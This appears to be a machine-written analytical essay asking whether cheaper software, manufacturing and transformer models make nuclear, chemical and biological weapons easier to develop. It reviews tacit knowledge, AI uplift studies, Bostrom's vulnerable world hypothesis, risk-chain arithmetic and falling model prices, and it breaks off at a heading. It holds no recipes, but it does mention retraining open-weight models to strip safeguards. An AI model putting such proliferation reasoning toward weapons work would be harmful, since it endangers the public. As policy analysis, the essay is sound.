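# Do cheaper software, cheaper manufacturing and the spread of transformer models make weapons easier to develop?

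## The claim, its terms and what would count against it

Governments have made most nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, because few others could assemble the money, equipment and trained people required. People have long disputed whether technical progress is reducing those requirements. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, traces the dispute over biological weapons to the 1980s. Synthetic biology, DNA synthesis, gene editing and now artificial intelligence (AI) each prompted warnings that untrained people would soon be able to do what had required experts. Ouagrham-Gormley thinks these warnings are exaggerated.

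Bajema (2018), in *WMD in the Digital Age*, took the other side, arguing that technologies such as 3D printing and synthetic biology let small groups rival larger institutions, but conceded that these technologies still had few direct links to weapons of mass destruction. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), from the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, similarly argues that AI reduces the talent, materials and time needed to create a potent threat, though so far it does not seem to let small groups threaten a nation's survival.

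The argument behind the worry has three steps, and any one of them can fail while the other two hold:

1. Cost: progress lowers the cost of a given result.
2. Access: the lower cost brings that result within reach of more actors, and smaller ones.
3. Transfer: what holds for software and manufactured goods also holds for weapons.

Everyday software and manufacturing illustrate both cost and access. Someone who cannot program can now describe a small application to a coding model and get one that works, which used to mean hiring a programmer. In manufacturing, every physical copy of a part costs material, labour and shipping, while the design file costs next to nothing to copy. A 3D printer, a machine that builds objects from such files, can then make the part wherever the user is.

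Transfer is the contested step, and an estimate by Generous and colleagues helps show why. Half a dozen mathematicians, each paid $20,000 a month, might produce one promising idea a year for factoring large numbers, the problem on which much encryption rests. That idea would cost roughly a million dollars and would probably fail. AI agents can generate and test a thousand candidate methods for a few hundred dollars. At $300 per thousand, each candidate costs 30 cents, so the agents would be as cost-effective as the mathematicians if each candidate were about three million times less likely to work.

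The estimate assumes that checking whether an attempt worked is cheap, as Generous and colleagues acknowledge. If *g* is the cost of generating an attempt, *t* the cost of testing it and *p* the chance that it works, one success costs (*g* + *t*)/*p* on average. In software, *t* is often close to zero, so lowering *g* lowers the total cost almost in proportion. When testing requires making something and seeing how it behaves, *t* is most of the cost, so lowering *g* changes little unless the ideas also become more likely to work. The division between cheap and expensive tests does not exactly match the one between digital and physical work, though. Generous and colleagues count some military problems, such as finding new ways to identify undersea vehicles, among those with cheap checks.

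### What stands in the way

A barrier is anything that stops a willing actor from finishing a weapon. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a case study of a former production plant in Kazakhstan, concludes that a militarily useful biological weapon is "not merely reducible to money, recipes, equipment, and infrastructure". Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists the requirements for nuclear weapons as fissile material, several kinds of scientist, processing plants, computing power, money, a test site and institutions able to run a very large construction project. Most items on such lists fall under seven barriers.

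| Barrier | What it covers | What could plausibly lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Wages, purchases, premises, failed attempts | Any tool that saves labour or avoids failures |
| Materials | Scarce or controlled ingredients | Very little, except where a machine can make the material, as with synthetic DNA |
| Equipment | Machines for making, measuring and protecting | Cheap machines, and software that makes them easier to run |
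| Explicit knowledge | Whatever people can write down and copy | Language models, on top of what the internet already did |
| Tacit knowledge | Know-how from practice or from colleagues | Depends on the kind |
| Organisation | Hiring, dividing the work, fitting the stages together | Software that lets fewer people do the same work |
| Secrecy | The need to avoid discovery | Smaller teams and fewer purchases, which leave fewer traces |

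A bottleneck is a step that still limits the whole project after other steps have become cheaper. Physicists on the wartime Manhattan Project expected the bottleneck to be fissile material and thought the bomb would be easy to design. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi recounted in The Independent that the laboratory at Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them on engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated. Informed people can misjudge which step is the bottleneck, which is a reason to distrust any argument that a weapon has become easier to develop just because one price has fallen.

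Getting past one barrier can also make another harder to overcome. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that covert programmes tend to organise themselves to avoid detection in ways that hinder learning. Export controls work partly by forcing a programme to buy from scattered suppliers, so that its parts fit together badly and it has to do extra research to make them work.

### Tacit knowledge

Much of the argument over AI and weapons is about one barrier, tacit knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that know-how "embodied in people rather than words, equations, or diagrams" is crucial to nuclear weapons work, so that if a generation of designers retired without successors, the weapons would be in some sense uninvented. They define explicit knowledge, as quoted by Carrigan (2007) in *Learning to build the bomb*,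 as whatever people can put into words or symbols and so store and copy impersonally. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has put into words or symbols, and perhaps nobody can.

The sociologist Harry Collins separates three kinds of tacit knowledge, and writers on biological weapons now usually use a closely related scheme.

Some know-how could be written down but hasn't been. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, calls it relational and says it is tacit for no deep reason, only because someone is keeping it secret or an expert does not realise what the learner needs to hear. Language models are most likely to help with this kind of tacit knowledge. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes models that infer the patterns behind experts' decisions and turn them into steps a novice can follow. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025)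 reports a multiple-choice test of biological know-how meant to be obscure to anyone outside the field or without hands-on experience. Every model tested scored above 63%, the 80th percentile among PhD experts, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. Those models are now old, but a more lasting limitation is that a multiple-choice test can only measure knowledge that someone has been able to write down.

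Collins calls bodily skills, such as riding a bicycle, somatic. Collins thinks science could in principle describe them, but reading a description does not teach anyone to perform them. There is disagreement about how quickly beginners learn the bodily skills used in laboratory work.

The third kind belongs to groups, and scholars use similar words for two different things. Collins means knowledge that people have because they belong to a society, and that nobody can foresee making explicit. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reports a recent argument by Collins and Thorne that language models cannot currently access this knowledge because it forms in conversations among small groups of experts. Weapons scholars usually mean something more local. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley uses "communal knowledge" for what a team builds up by working together. No member holds all of it, and it tends to disappear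 when the team breaks up.

Researchers disagree about how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects that even flawless instructions from a model are still explicit knowledge, and that a beginner cannot tell them from flawed ones. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, of the biosecurity group SecureBio, respond in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the term lumps basic laboratory technique together with expert judgement, which makes several separate obstacles look like a single large one. Both views can be right about different projects. As Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* explains, AI makes a large difference if finding information is the hard part, and a smaller one if the hard part is physical work that depends on feel and practice.

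The other disagreement is about whether the need for tacit knowledge is a permanent barrier. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a standard method for copying DNA. At first each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work, but laboratories now buy a machine with that skill built in. Cheap machines can therefore lower this barrier without language models. Revill and Jefferson likewise find that information technology has partly eroded some tacit knowledge. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge will probably not stop a nuclear weapons programme, but will make it fail more often early on, cost more and take longer.

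### Transformer models, open weights and uplift

A transformer is a type of neural network, which is a program made of layers of simple units. Adjustable numbers called weights set the strength of the connections between units. During training, the program predicts what comes next in a very large body of text and adjusts its weights whenever it is wrong. The transformer's distinguishing feature is a mechanism called attention, which gives more influence to the parts of the input most relevant to the part being processed, such as the earlier words that determine the meaning of a later one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 independent experts, most leading general-purpose models use this design. The best-known transformers are language models such as those behind ChatGPT, but transformers also process images and speech.

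A company that keeps a model's weights private and offers the model only through its own service can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. Users can retrain it to remove its safeguards, nobody else sees what they ask it, and the developer cannot recall it. The best open-weight model may therefore matter more for the access step than the best model overall.

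Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a tool than with the best alternative they already had. Some organisations use the word more loosely. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that the research organisation RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI, that the UK AI Safety Institute ties it to harmful tasks, and that OpenAI has used it for differences between one model version and the next. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes uplift studies simply as measuring how much a model actually increases a would-be attacker's capabilities.

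The size of any uplift depends on the baseline. A common design, described in the *International AI Safety Report*, compares people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. This suits the question of whether language models as a whole have made weapons easier to develop, provided the comparison group doesn't use AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that some people in that group may use a model against the rules, and if it helps them, the trial will understate the uplift. A company deciding whether to release one more model faces the narrower question of how much it adds to the models people can already use.

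### Which actor, and how far

The same tool can help one actor a great deal and another hardly at all. A lone novice has little or no training in the field and lacks nearly everything in the table. A trained group has some relevant scientists and some money, but no government support. A state can buy or build most of what it needs, and would mainly gain time, lower costs and a smaller chance of discovery. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an ongoing debate over whether AI mostly helps people who already have expertise or brings in people who have none.

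Even "novice" needs a definition. The biological tests in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study by Amazon staff and outside weapons specialists, used participants who had passed at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the field. Their results do not apply to someone who left school at sixteen or to a trained microbiologist.

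For each actor, the questions are whether a barrier falls and whether it falls far enough to matter. Suppose a project has seven stages and a group has a 50% chance of succeeding at each, independently of the others. The group will finish about 0.8% of the time. A tool that guarantees success at one stage only doubles this to 1.6%, while a tool that raises every stage from 50% to 80% brings it to 21%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a general-purpose assistant that helps a little at every stage could matter more than a machine that solves a single stage outright. How much a doubling matters also depends on how many groups try and how much harm one success would do.

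Gupta and colleagues got different answers to the two questions in one study. On one measure, expert-level instruction appeared across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear planning. But they confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons, defining it as a statistically significant gain of meaningful size over public tools.

### What each kind of evidence can bear

Theoretical work, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, can show what would follow if mass destruction became cheap, but not whether that is happening. Price records test the cost step directly but don't show who buys. Figures on who carries out cyberattacks or prints working guns are evidence about access. The cyberattack figures are also evidence about weapons, because the software is the weapon.

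The history of weapons programmes is the only evidence about whole projects, which face every barrier at once. There is little such evidence, much of it is secret, and nearly all of it predates language models.

Experiments with people can isolate what a tool adds if researchers assign the tool at random. Participants may answer questions or write plans (a desk experiment) or do physical biology work (a wet-lab experiment). For legal and safety reasons researchers usually substitute harmless tasks, so someone still has to argue that success at the substitute predicts success at the real task. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard, asks researchers to state which effects their study was large enough to detect, because a small trial can miss a real effect. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) advises against formal yes-or-no tests and recommends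 describing closely how people use the AI instead. That is good advice for learning why a tool helps, but it is less useful for deciding whether the help is large.

Misuse reports show that people try to misuse these technologies, and sometimes how far they get. Many come from companies that monitor their own services and cannot see models running on private machines. Expert forecasts fill gaps in the data, but they reflect any mistaken beliefs the experts hold.

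The cost step would fail if the price of one component fell but the price of a complete result, including testing and failed attempts, stayed the same. The access step would fail if tools had been cheap for years and still only the same few well-funded actors got results with them. Two findings would count against the transfer step. The first is that several weapons programmes had better tools than their predecessors but stalled at the same stages for just as long. The second is that novices with AI did no better than novices without it in large wet-lab trials using current models with their safeguards off.

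An absence of attacks would be much weaker evidence against the claim. Few people want to carry out such an attack, police stop some of those who do, and weapons can become much easier to develop before anyone willing to use them tries to make one.

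## Arguments and models of how progress spreads destructive power

### From Joy's essay to "easy nukes"

The modern version of the argument dates from April 2000, when Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, published the essay *Why the future doesn't need us* in Wired magazine. Joy (2000) pointed out that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and that chemical and biological programmes had tended to be large operations. He argued that genetics, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) would need neither big facilities nor rare materials. Anyone with the knowledge could misuse them, and Joy called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

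Joy also feared that engineered organisms and molecular machines might copy themselves, so that the damage would no longer depend on how much an attacker could build. Self-replication would increase the harm from a successful attack without making the first working copy easier to produce. Joy's claim about access holds only if materials, equipment and organisation stop mattering, leaving explicit knowledge as the only barrier.

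In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom's example is an easily made nuclear bomb. After the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, it turned out that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough.

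Szilard would want to keep the discovery secret, but could hardly persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. A government could ban nuclear physics, but the students and professors it shut out would guess at the reason, and scientists abroad would make the discovery themselves. Confiscating glass, metal and batteries would be close to impossible. Bostrom concludes that humanity was lucky that nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to make. In the real world, the scarcity of fissile material has held back proliferation far longer than secrecy could have.

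From this case Bostrom builds a general definition. A Type-1 vulnerability exists when some technology is so destructive, and so easy to use, that a small number of people who want mass destruction will very probably devastate civilisation with it. "Devastate" means killing at least 15% of the world's population, or more than halving global economic output for over a decade. The definition takes for granted what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition, which has three parts:

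- States cannot watch people closely enough to stop almost every individual or small group from doing something that nearly everyone opposes.
- Countries have no reliable way to solve global problems together, so one badly policed country can endanger all the others.
- Motives vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

A more destructive weapon can count as a Type-1 vulnerability even if it is harder to make. Bostrom imagines five semi-skilled people who need a year to build one small nuclear device. That would make well-funded terrorists more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive, so it might not count as a Type-1 vulnerability. It would count if the same five people could, in a year, make a biological weapon that killed billions from a single release. Weapons can therefore become a good deal easier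 to develop while the world remains far from Bostrom's threshold.

The step from "easy" to "almost certain" is statistical. Suppose one person in a million would use such a weapon. If nine heads of government have it, the chance that at least one would use it is about one in 110,000. If ten million people have it, about ten would use it, and the chance that none would is below one in 20,000. These numbers are invented, and they assume that people who acquire the means are as likely to want destruction as anyone else. Bostrom says only that the chance for a randomly chosen person is "small but appreciable", and the result depends heavily on how small it is.

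### Two replies to Bostrom

Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident that the world isn't vulnerable. The economist Robin Hanson answered an early version of the paper in a 2018 blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, but he was more interested in the people who claimed that the world is vulnerable. Many in the technology industry were saying that guns, bombs, poisons, germs and hacking let ever smaller groups do ever more damage. Hanson had not yet seen anyone produce a data series showing this trend for any of these means.

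The post quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone 200 or 2,000 years earlier. It also quotes Anders Sandberg, then a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, who had plotted an index of weapons' lethality over time. Lethality rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and the nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage done by small actors.

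This is a fair objection to Joy, who had made his prediction eighteen years earlier, leaving time for it to show up in the figures. It is weaker against Bostrom, because a single discovery could produce a black ball with no trend beforehand. Deaths also depend on how many people want to kill, so weapons could become easier to make without deaths rising. Hanson also worried about policy, because some extreme and unlikely scenarios are reasons for stronger government and others are reasons against it, and he doubts that anyone can weigh the two sets against each other.

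The physicist Michael Nielsen is more sympathetic. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), he asks whether there are "recipes for ruin", meaning cheap and simple instructions for causing catastrophe. He uses the term "Friendly World Hypothesis" for the view that science is extremely unlikely to find one. He thinks most people who work on technology assume this view without arguing for it, and that intuition is a poor guide here. Admiral William Leahy, for example, had taught physics and chemistry and knew naval weapons well, but said that the atomic bomb would never go off. Weapon designers also search deliberately, so it is no reassurance that such a recipe has not arisen by accident in nature.

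Nielsen doubts, though, that anyone can test the hypothesis in the usual way, since it covers every technology people might ever invent. An invention's danger also depends on what else exists: fire is a smaller threat to a city that has fire engines and building codes. Nielsen would rather develop protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones than accept the pervasive surveillance that Bostrom considers as a remedy, but also explores whether surveillance could be designed to protect liberty.

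The thought experiment still helps identify what to look for, which is a fall in *all* the barriers at once. Recognising such a fall requires some account of how falling costs reach different people.

### The access effect and the performance effect

The standard account for AI comes from two papers. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) examines who gains when AI systems learn more from the same data. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) applies the same reasoning to spending on computation.

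Let *i* be the money that someone invests in training a model. A function *f*ₕ, which stands for the price of hardware, converts the money into a number of computing operations. A second function, *f*ₐ, stands for the quality of the algorithms and converts those operations into performance *p*, such as accuracy on a test:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

More money buys more performance at any given time, and the same amount buys more each year as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve.

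A fixed budget buys more performance each year. This is the performance effect, and it benefits everyone, including the biggest spenders. The access effect is that reaching a given level of performance takes a smaller budget each year. For example, by one measure that Pilz and colleagues cite, the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed accuracy fell from over $1,000 to $5 in four years. On a graph of performance against investment, both effects result from the curve shifting up and to the left.

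The model also explains why leaders reach new capabilities first. Suppose a capability appears once performance reaches a certain level. If everyone has the same chips and algorithms, whoever spends the most reaches it first, and the others follow as efficiency improves. Suppose, for illustration, that efficiency doubles every year and that a company spending $1 billion on training is first to reach that level. A firm with $10 million must wait for efficiency to rise a hundredfold, which takes between six and seven years. Someone with $10,000 must wait nearly seventeen years. By then the first company is far ahead, even if its budget hasn't changed.

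Pilz and colleagues then relax their assumptions. Some of the changes lengthen the wait, because leading companies have increased their spending much faster than everyone else and increasingly keep their algorithms secret. Others shorten it, because the simple version of the model lets people use only AI models they have trained themselves, and hardly anyone who misuses a language model will have trained it. Once a company publishes a model's weights, or someone steals them, the person with $10,000 needs only enough computing power to run the model. For weapons, the most important delay is therefore usually the one between the first model with a dangerous capability and the first open-weight model that has it.

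A leader's advantage can also stop mattering. Pilz and colleagues describe performance ceilings, beyond which a better model is no more useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a company with a thousand times its rival's budget gains almost nothing at that task. Advice to a weapon builder could have a similar ceiling. If a project needs only a certain standard of help, a builder whose model meets that standard would gain nothing from a better one.

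Similar reasoning should hold for other tools. If 3D printers get cheaper, more hobbyists can afford one, but a government laboratory can also buy more printers or better ones. Falling costs can therefore bring in new actors without letting them catch up with states.

### When a lead helps defenders

Defenders use the same tools, so cheaper technology does not automatically favour attackers. Tucker and colleagues give the example of software that finds security flaws, which attackers can use to break into a program and developers can use to repair it before release. They conclude that the net effect depends on whether the field naturally favours attack or defence, how quickly people adopt the defences, and whether attackers or defenders gain more from each improvement.

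The performance effect gives defenders an opportunity to find weaknesses before attackers with weaker models do, if the companies with the most capable models want to prevent attacks. Their advantage can last even after models stop improving, because a company with more computing power can run many more copies of an equally good model. This plan is realistic for software, where there is already evidence that cheap AI helps defenders. Once someone has written a fix, copying it costs almost nothing, although people still have to install it.

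The lead protects people only if, before followers catch up, the developer notices that its model has the dangerous capability, someone then designs a defence, and people put it in place. Pilz and colleagues warn that some capabilities may become apparent only after release. With the invented figures above, defenders had six years before a $10 million firm caught up. If a comparable open-weight model appears after six months, they have only that long, which may be enough to repair a program but is very little time to develop, test and manufacture a medicine.

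In some fields even a large lead may not be enough for defence. Pilz and colleagues suggest that a very capable model of proteins might fail to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Healing a body may be so much harder than harming it that a better model cannot make up the difference. They name biotechnology as a field that may greatly favour attack. They offer no measurement to support this judgement, but it is one reason why evidence about hacking does not carry over directly to biological weapons.

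### Scarce materials and long sequences

The formula for *p* covers only a model's performance, and a weapon needs much more than that. Sceptics base their main reply on this point, arguing that a fall in civilian prices can mislead when a project also depends on something scarce or has many steps that must all succeed.

Arithmetic in Nielsen's notes illustrates the problem of scarcity. At wholesale electricity prices, the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost roughly $50,000, while the Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in today's money. Energy was not the main expense, so cheaper electricity would have done little to spread the bomb. Once a state has built the whole industry, extra explosive power is cheap. Nielsen calculates a cost of about $8,000 per kilotonne for one large American bomb, including development. The barrier is the cost of getting started, which can't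 be seen in figures for cost per weapon or per kilotonne.

A legitimate business rarely has this problem. When software becomes cheaper to write, a small firm can buy hosting, payment processing and legal advice on the open market, so its total costs fall. A covert weapons project can't buy what it lacks that way. If computing makes up a tenth of the project's costs (an invented share), free computing cuts the total by a tenth and leaves the builder just as short of material.

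Olvera makes the argument from long sequences in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, using the same arithmetic as the invented seven-stage project described earlier. Olvera concludes that an unskilled person's odds of success will remain extremely low even if a language model helps with some of the steps. Changing the invented project in a few ways shows how far that conclusion holds.

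| Change to the invented project | Chance at each step | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% at all seven | 0.8% |
| A tool helps with three steps | 90% at three, 50% at four | 4.6% |
| Three tries at the whole project | 50% at all seven, each time | 2.3% |
| Three tries at every step | 87.5% at all seven | 39% |
| One step stays nearly impossible | 1% at one, 100% at six | 1% |

With help at three of the seven steps, the chance of finishing is 0.9³ × 0.5⁴, or 4.6%. Olvera is right that this is low, but it is almost six times the chance without help.

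Retries sharply raise the chance of success, even when no step becomes easier. A person who gets three independent tries at a step fails all three only one time in eight. The chance of passing each step therefore rises from 50% to 87.5%, and the chance of passing all seven rises to 39%. Cheap inputs matter partly because someone who can afford to spoil two batches of material is in a much better position than someone equally clumsy who can afford only one.

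However, a builder can retry a single step only if they know which one went wrong. Someone who can test only the finished product must repeat the entire project. Three full attempts bring the chance of success to 2.3%, and it would take about 64 to match the 39%. Olvera notes that checking each stage adds risk and delay, and that people who skip the checks discover their failures several stages later. Retries also raise the secrecy barrier, since every repeated purchase is another chance for someone to notice.

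The tries must also be independent, and often they aren't. Suppose the 50% at each step means that half of all people have the necessary skill and always succeed, while the other half lack it and always fail. Anyone who fails a step once will then fail it all three times, and the chance of finishing stays at 0.8% however cheap the materials become. Real failures come from both bad luck and missing skill. Cheap materials make up for bad luck by allowing more tries, but they help with missing skill only if the person learns from each failure. An adviser who can explain what went wrong might help more with that than another batch would. Only experiments can show whether language models can fill that role.

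### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

Multiplying averages also ignores the fact that people who are good at one step tend to be good at the next. If half of all groups have a 90% chance of success at each of seven steps and the other half have a 10% chance, the average at each step is 50%. Multiplying those averages gives a less than 1% chance of finishing, but the true average is about 24%, and the stronger half accounts for almost all of it. Identifying dangerous groups therefore requires knowing how ability varies among them.

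*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020, in *Health Security*) uses a model to examine whether the greater biological risk comes from the many actors with few resources or the few with many. In the model, an actor must get through *N* independent steps between intention and attack. The chance of passing each step depends on the actor's power, a single measure of resources and ability. It follows an S-shaped curve that is close to zero for weak actors, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off for strong ones. Power is distributed according to a power law, so weak actors are extremely common and strong ones very rare.

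In one model, where an attack takes several steps, a powerful actor would probably be behind any attack that happened, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely source. If some steps are harder than others, the hardest one does the most to limit who succeeds.

A cruder version with invented numbers shows why. It has 10,000 weak actors, each with a 20% chance of succeeding at each step, and ten strong actors, each with a 90% chance.

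| Invented case | Expected successes, 10,000 weak actors | Expected successes, 10 strong actors |
|---|---|---|
| Seven steps | 0.13 | 4.8 |
| Three steps | 80 | 7.3 |
| Seven steps, weak actors improve to 50% at each | 78 | 4.8 |

With seven steps, the ten strong actors produce nearly 40 times as many successes as the 10,000 weak ones, but with three steps the weak actors produce eleven times as many as the strong. The weak actors stay ahead up to four steps and fall behind at five. A technology that removes a few steps, for instance by letting people buy a finished component they once had to make, could therefore greatly change who is dangerous without helping states much.

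In the last row, weak actors improve from 20% to 50% at every step, and they dominate even with all seven steps in place. The model therefore does not predict that weak actors will stay harmless just because the chain is long. Its result depends on how much a tool helps them, and on whether it helps at every step or only at some.

Michael Montague, a biosecurity scholar at Johns Hopkins University, argues in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (2023) that one stage in developing a new biological weapon able to cause a global catastrophe is at least tens of thousands of times harder than the stages before it, and that advances in biotechnology and AI do not make it easier. If this is right, only well-resourced actors who mean to cause harm could succeed. The last row of the first table would then describe the situation, in which no improvement at other steps can raise the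 overall chance of success above the chance at the hardest step. Montague infers the difficulty from general reasoning about how living things behave outside a laboratory and does not measure it. The argument also applies only to novel agents with global reach, so it does not rule out smaller attacks with known agents.

### Small chances and many people

Even a 0.8% chance of success matters if enough people try. If 100 groups independently attempted the invented seven-step project, the chance that at least one would finish would be 54%. A tool that raised each group's chance to 4.6% would raise that figure to 99%. If only one group tried, the tool would raise the overall risk from 0.8% to just 4.6%. Attackers have historically been rare, so the single-group case may be closer to reality, but a tool that makes success more likely could also persuade more people to try.

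In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), John Sotos, a physician with the California National Guard, models the survival of civilisation using only two quantities: *E*, the number of people or states able to end civilisation, and *P*, the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. In this model, civilisation survives *y* years with probability (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*). Its median survival time is about 0.7/(*E* × *P*) years, so doubling the number of capable actors halves the median survival time.

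Sotos estimated *E* for a future genetic technique by counting the scientists who had published at least five papers on genetic techniques over eight years, about 180,000 people. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) uses the same formula to calculate that civilisation's median survival would be 3.8 years if each of those scientists had a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing the disaster that ends it. If the project also required a billion dollars, only 2,755 people and families could pay for it, and the median would rise to 251 years.

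Adding one barrier therefore changes the answer by a factor of 65, which is a good reason to distrust the shorter figure. Sotos defines *E* as the number of people who can make or obtain the weapon and also deliver it, but a list of published authors measures only knowledge and perhaps some laboratory skill. For nuclear weapons, Sotos puts *E* at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia, even though the designs are comparatively well known. Counting physicists instead would have greatly overstated *E*. Good defences also reduce *E*, since a weapon that can no longer end civilisation no longer counts.

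A more careful use of the same idea estimates each part of the risk separately, so that people can dispute the estimates one at a time. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a study from the research group GovAI, Righetti (2025) considers lone attackers and very small groups who might start an epidemic. Righetti estimates how many people could do the technical work and avoid being stopped, what share of them would try in a given year, and how often an attempt would lead to an epidemic. Together, these estimates give a 0.15% chance of such an epidemic per year, with a plausible range from 0.02% to 1.4%. If AI let an extra tenth of science and engineering graduates do the laboratory work and also helped attackers plan, Righetti estimates that the chance would rise to about 1% per year, with a range from 0.15% to 13%.

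In that scenario the number of capable people grows elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, while the risk grows about sevenfold. The risk grows less because Righetti thinks trained biologists are several times more likely to try than the graduates and others who make up most of the newcomers. The assumed share who try is well below one in a million for every group, and there are very few historical cases from which to estimate it. The risk ranges with and without AI also overlap, so one person who accepts the whole model could still estimate a lower risk with AI than another person estimates without it.

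Cassidy Nelson, co-author of the risk-chain model, and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, have since complained that AI companies pay so much attention to the "lone wolf virus terrorist" that states and organised terrorist groups get too little scrutiny. Al Mauroni quotes their complaint in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*. The risk-chain model supports their view when the chain is long, because help with the last few steps then makes the largest absolute difference to a group that can already complete most of the steps.

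## The falling price and wide spread of transformer models

If AI spreads as Pilz and colleagues describe, a given level of performance should cost less every year. Companies publish what they charge for their models, so this prediction can be checked. They quote prices per million tokens, where a token is a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) compares GPT-3, which cost $60 per million tokens in June 2020, with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which cost $0.10 in February 2025. The price fell 600-fold, or roughly fourfold a year, and the newer model is also much better. But the price per token makes newer models look cheaper than they are, because many of them work through a problem at length before answering and users pay for all of that text.

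### The price of a fixed score

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) instead calculated the cost of running whole benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged at the time, using archived web pages covering April 2024 to November 2025. They then used a regression to estimate how much the price of achieving a given score fell each year. Their main results exclude any model that cost more and scored lower than an earlier one, because a buyer would have had no reason to choose it.

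| Benchmark | What it tests | Yearly fall, best-value models | 90% interval | Yearly fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
| AIME | Competition mathematics | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | 1.6-fold |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as a 5- to 10-fold fall in price each year. At the fivefold rate, a task that costs $1,000 now would cost $8 after three years (1,000/5³), and at the tenfold rate it would cost $1. Compounding also magnifies the uncertainty, so the two ends of the GPQA-Diamond interval imply prices of about $70 and 65 cents after three years.

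Prices seem to fall fastest for the most advanced capabilities, which also start out expensive. On GPQA-Diamond, the price of reaching a score in the top band fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching one in the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold a year. At the slower rate, the $1,000 task would still cost about $200 after three years.

Part of the fall in prices comes from competition between sellers. To exclude this, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which any company can host, so nobody can charge much more than the computing costs. Those prices fell about 4.6-fold a year. Hardware for a fixed level of performance gets about 30% cheaper a year, which leaves a roughly threefold yearly gain from better models and software. Someone who runs a model privately benefits from the cheaper hardware and the better models and software, but not from competition between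 sellers.

These figures are far below an earlier estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, which had prices falling between tenfold and a thousandfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the earlier estimate's use of prices per token, and partly to its inclusion of 2023, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. Epoch AI's later *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives a similar figure to theirs, a fall of "very roughly" 5 to 10 times a year. Its example comes from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025 one of OpenAI's models needed about 43 million tokens of output to solve 27% of them. By December a newer one needed about 5 million. The newer model's tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, equivalent to fivefold a year.

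### The cost of training

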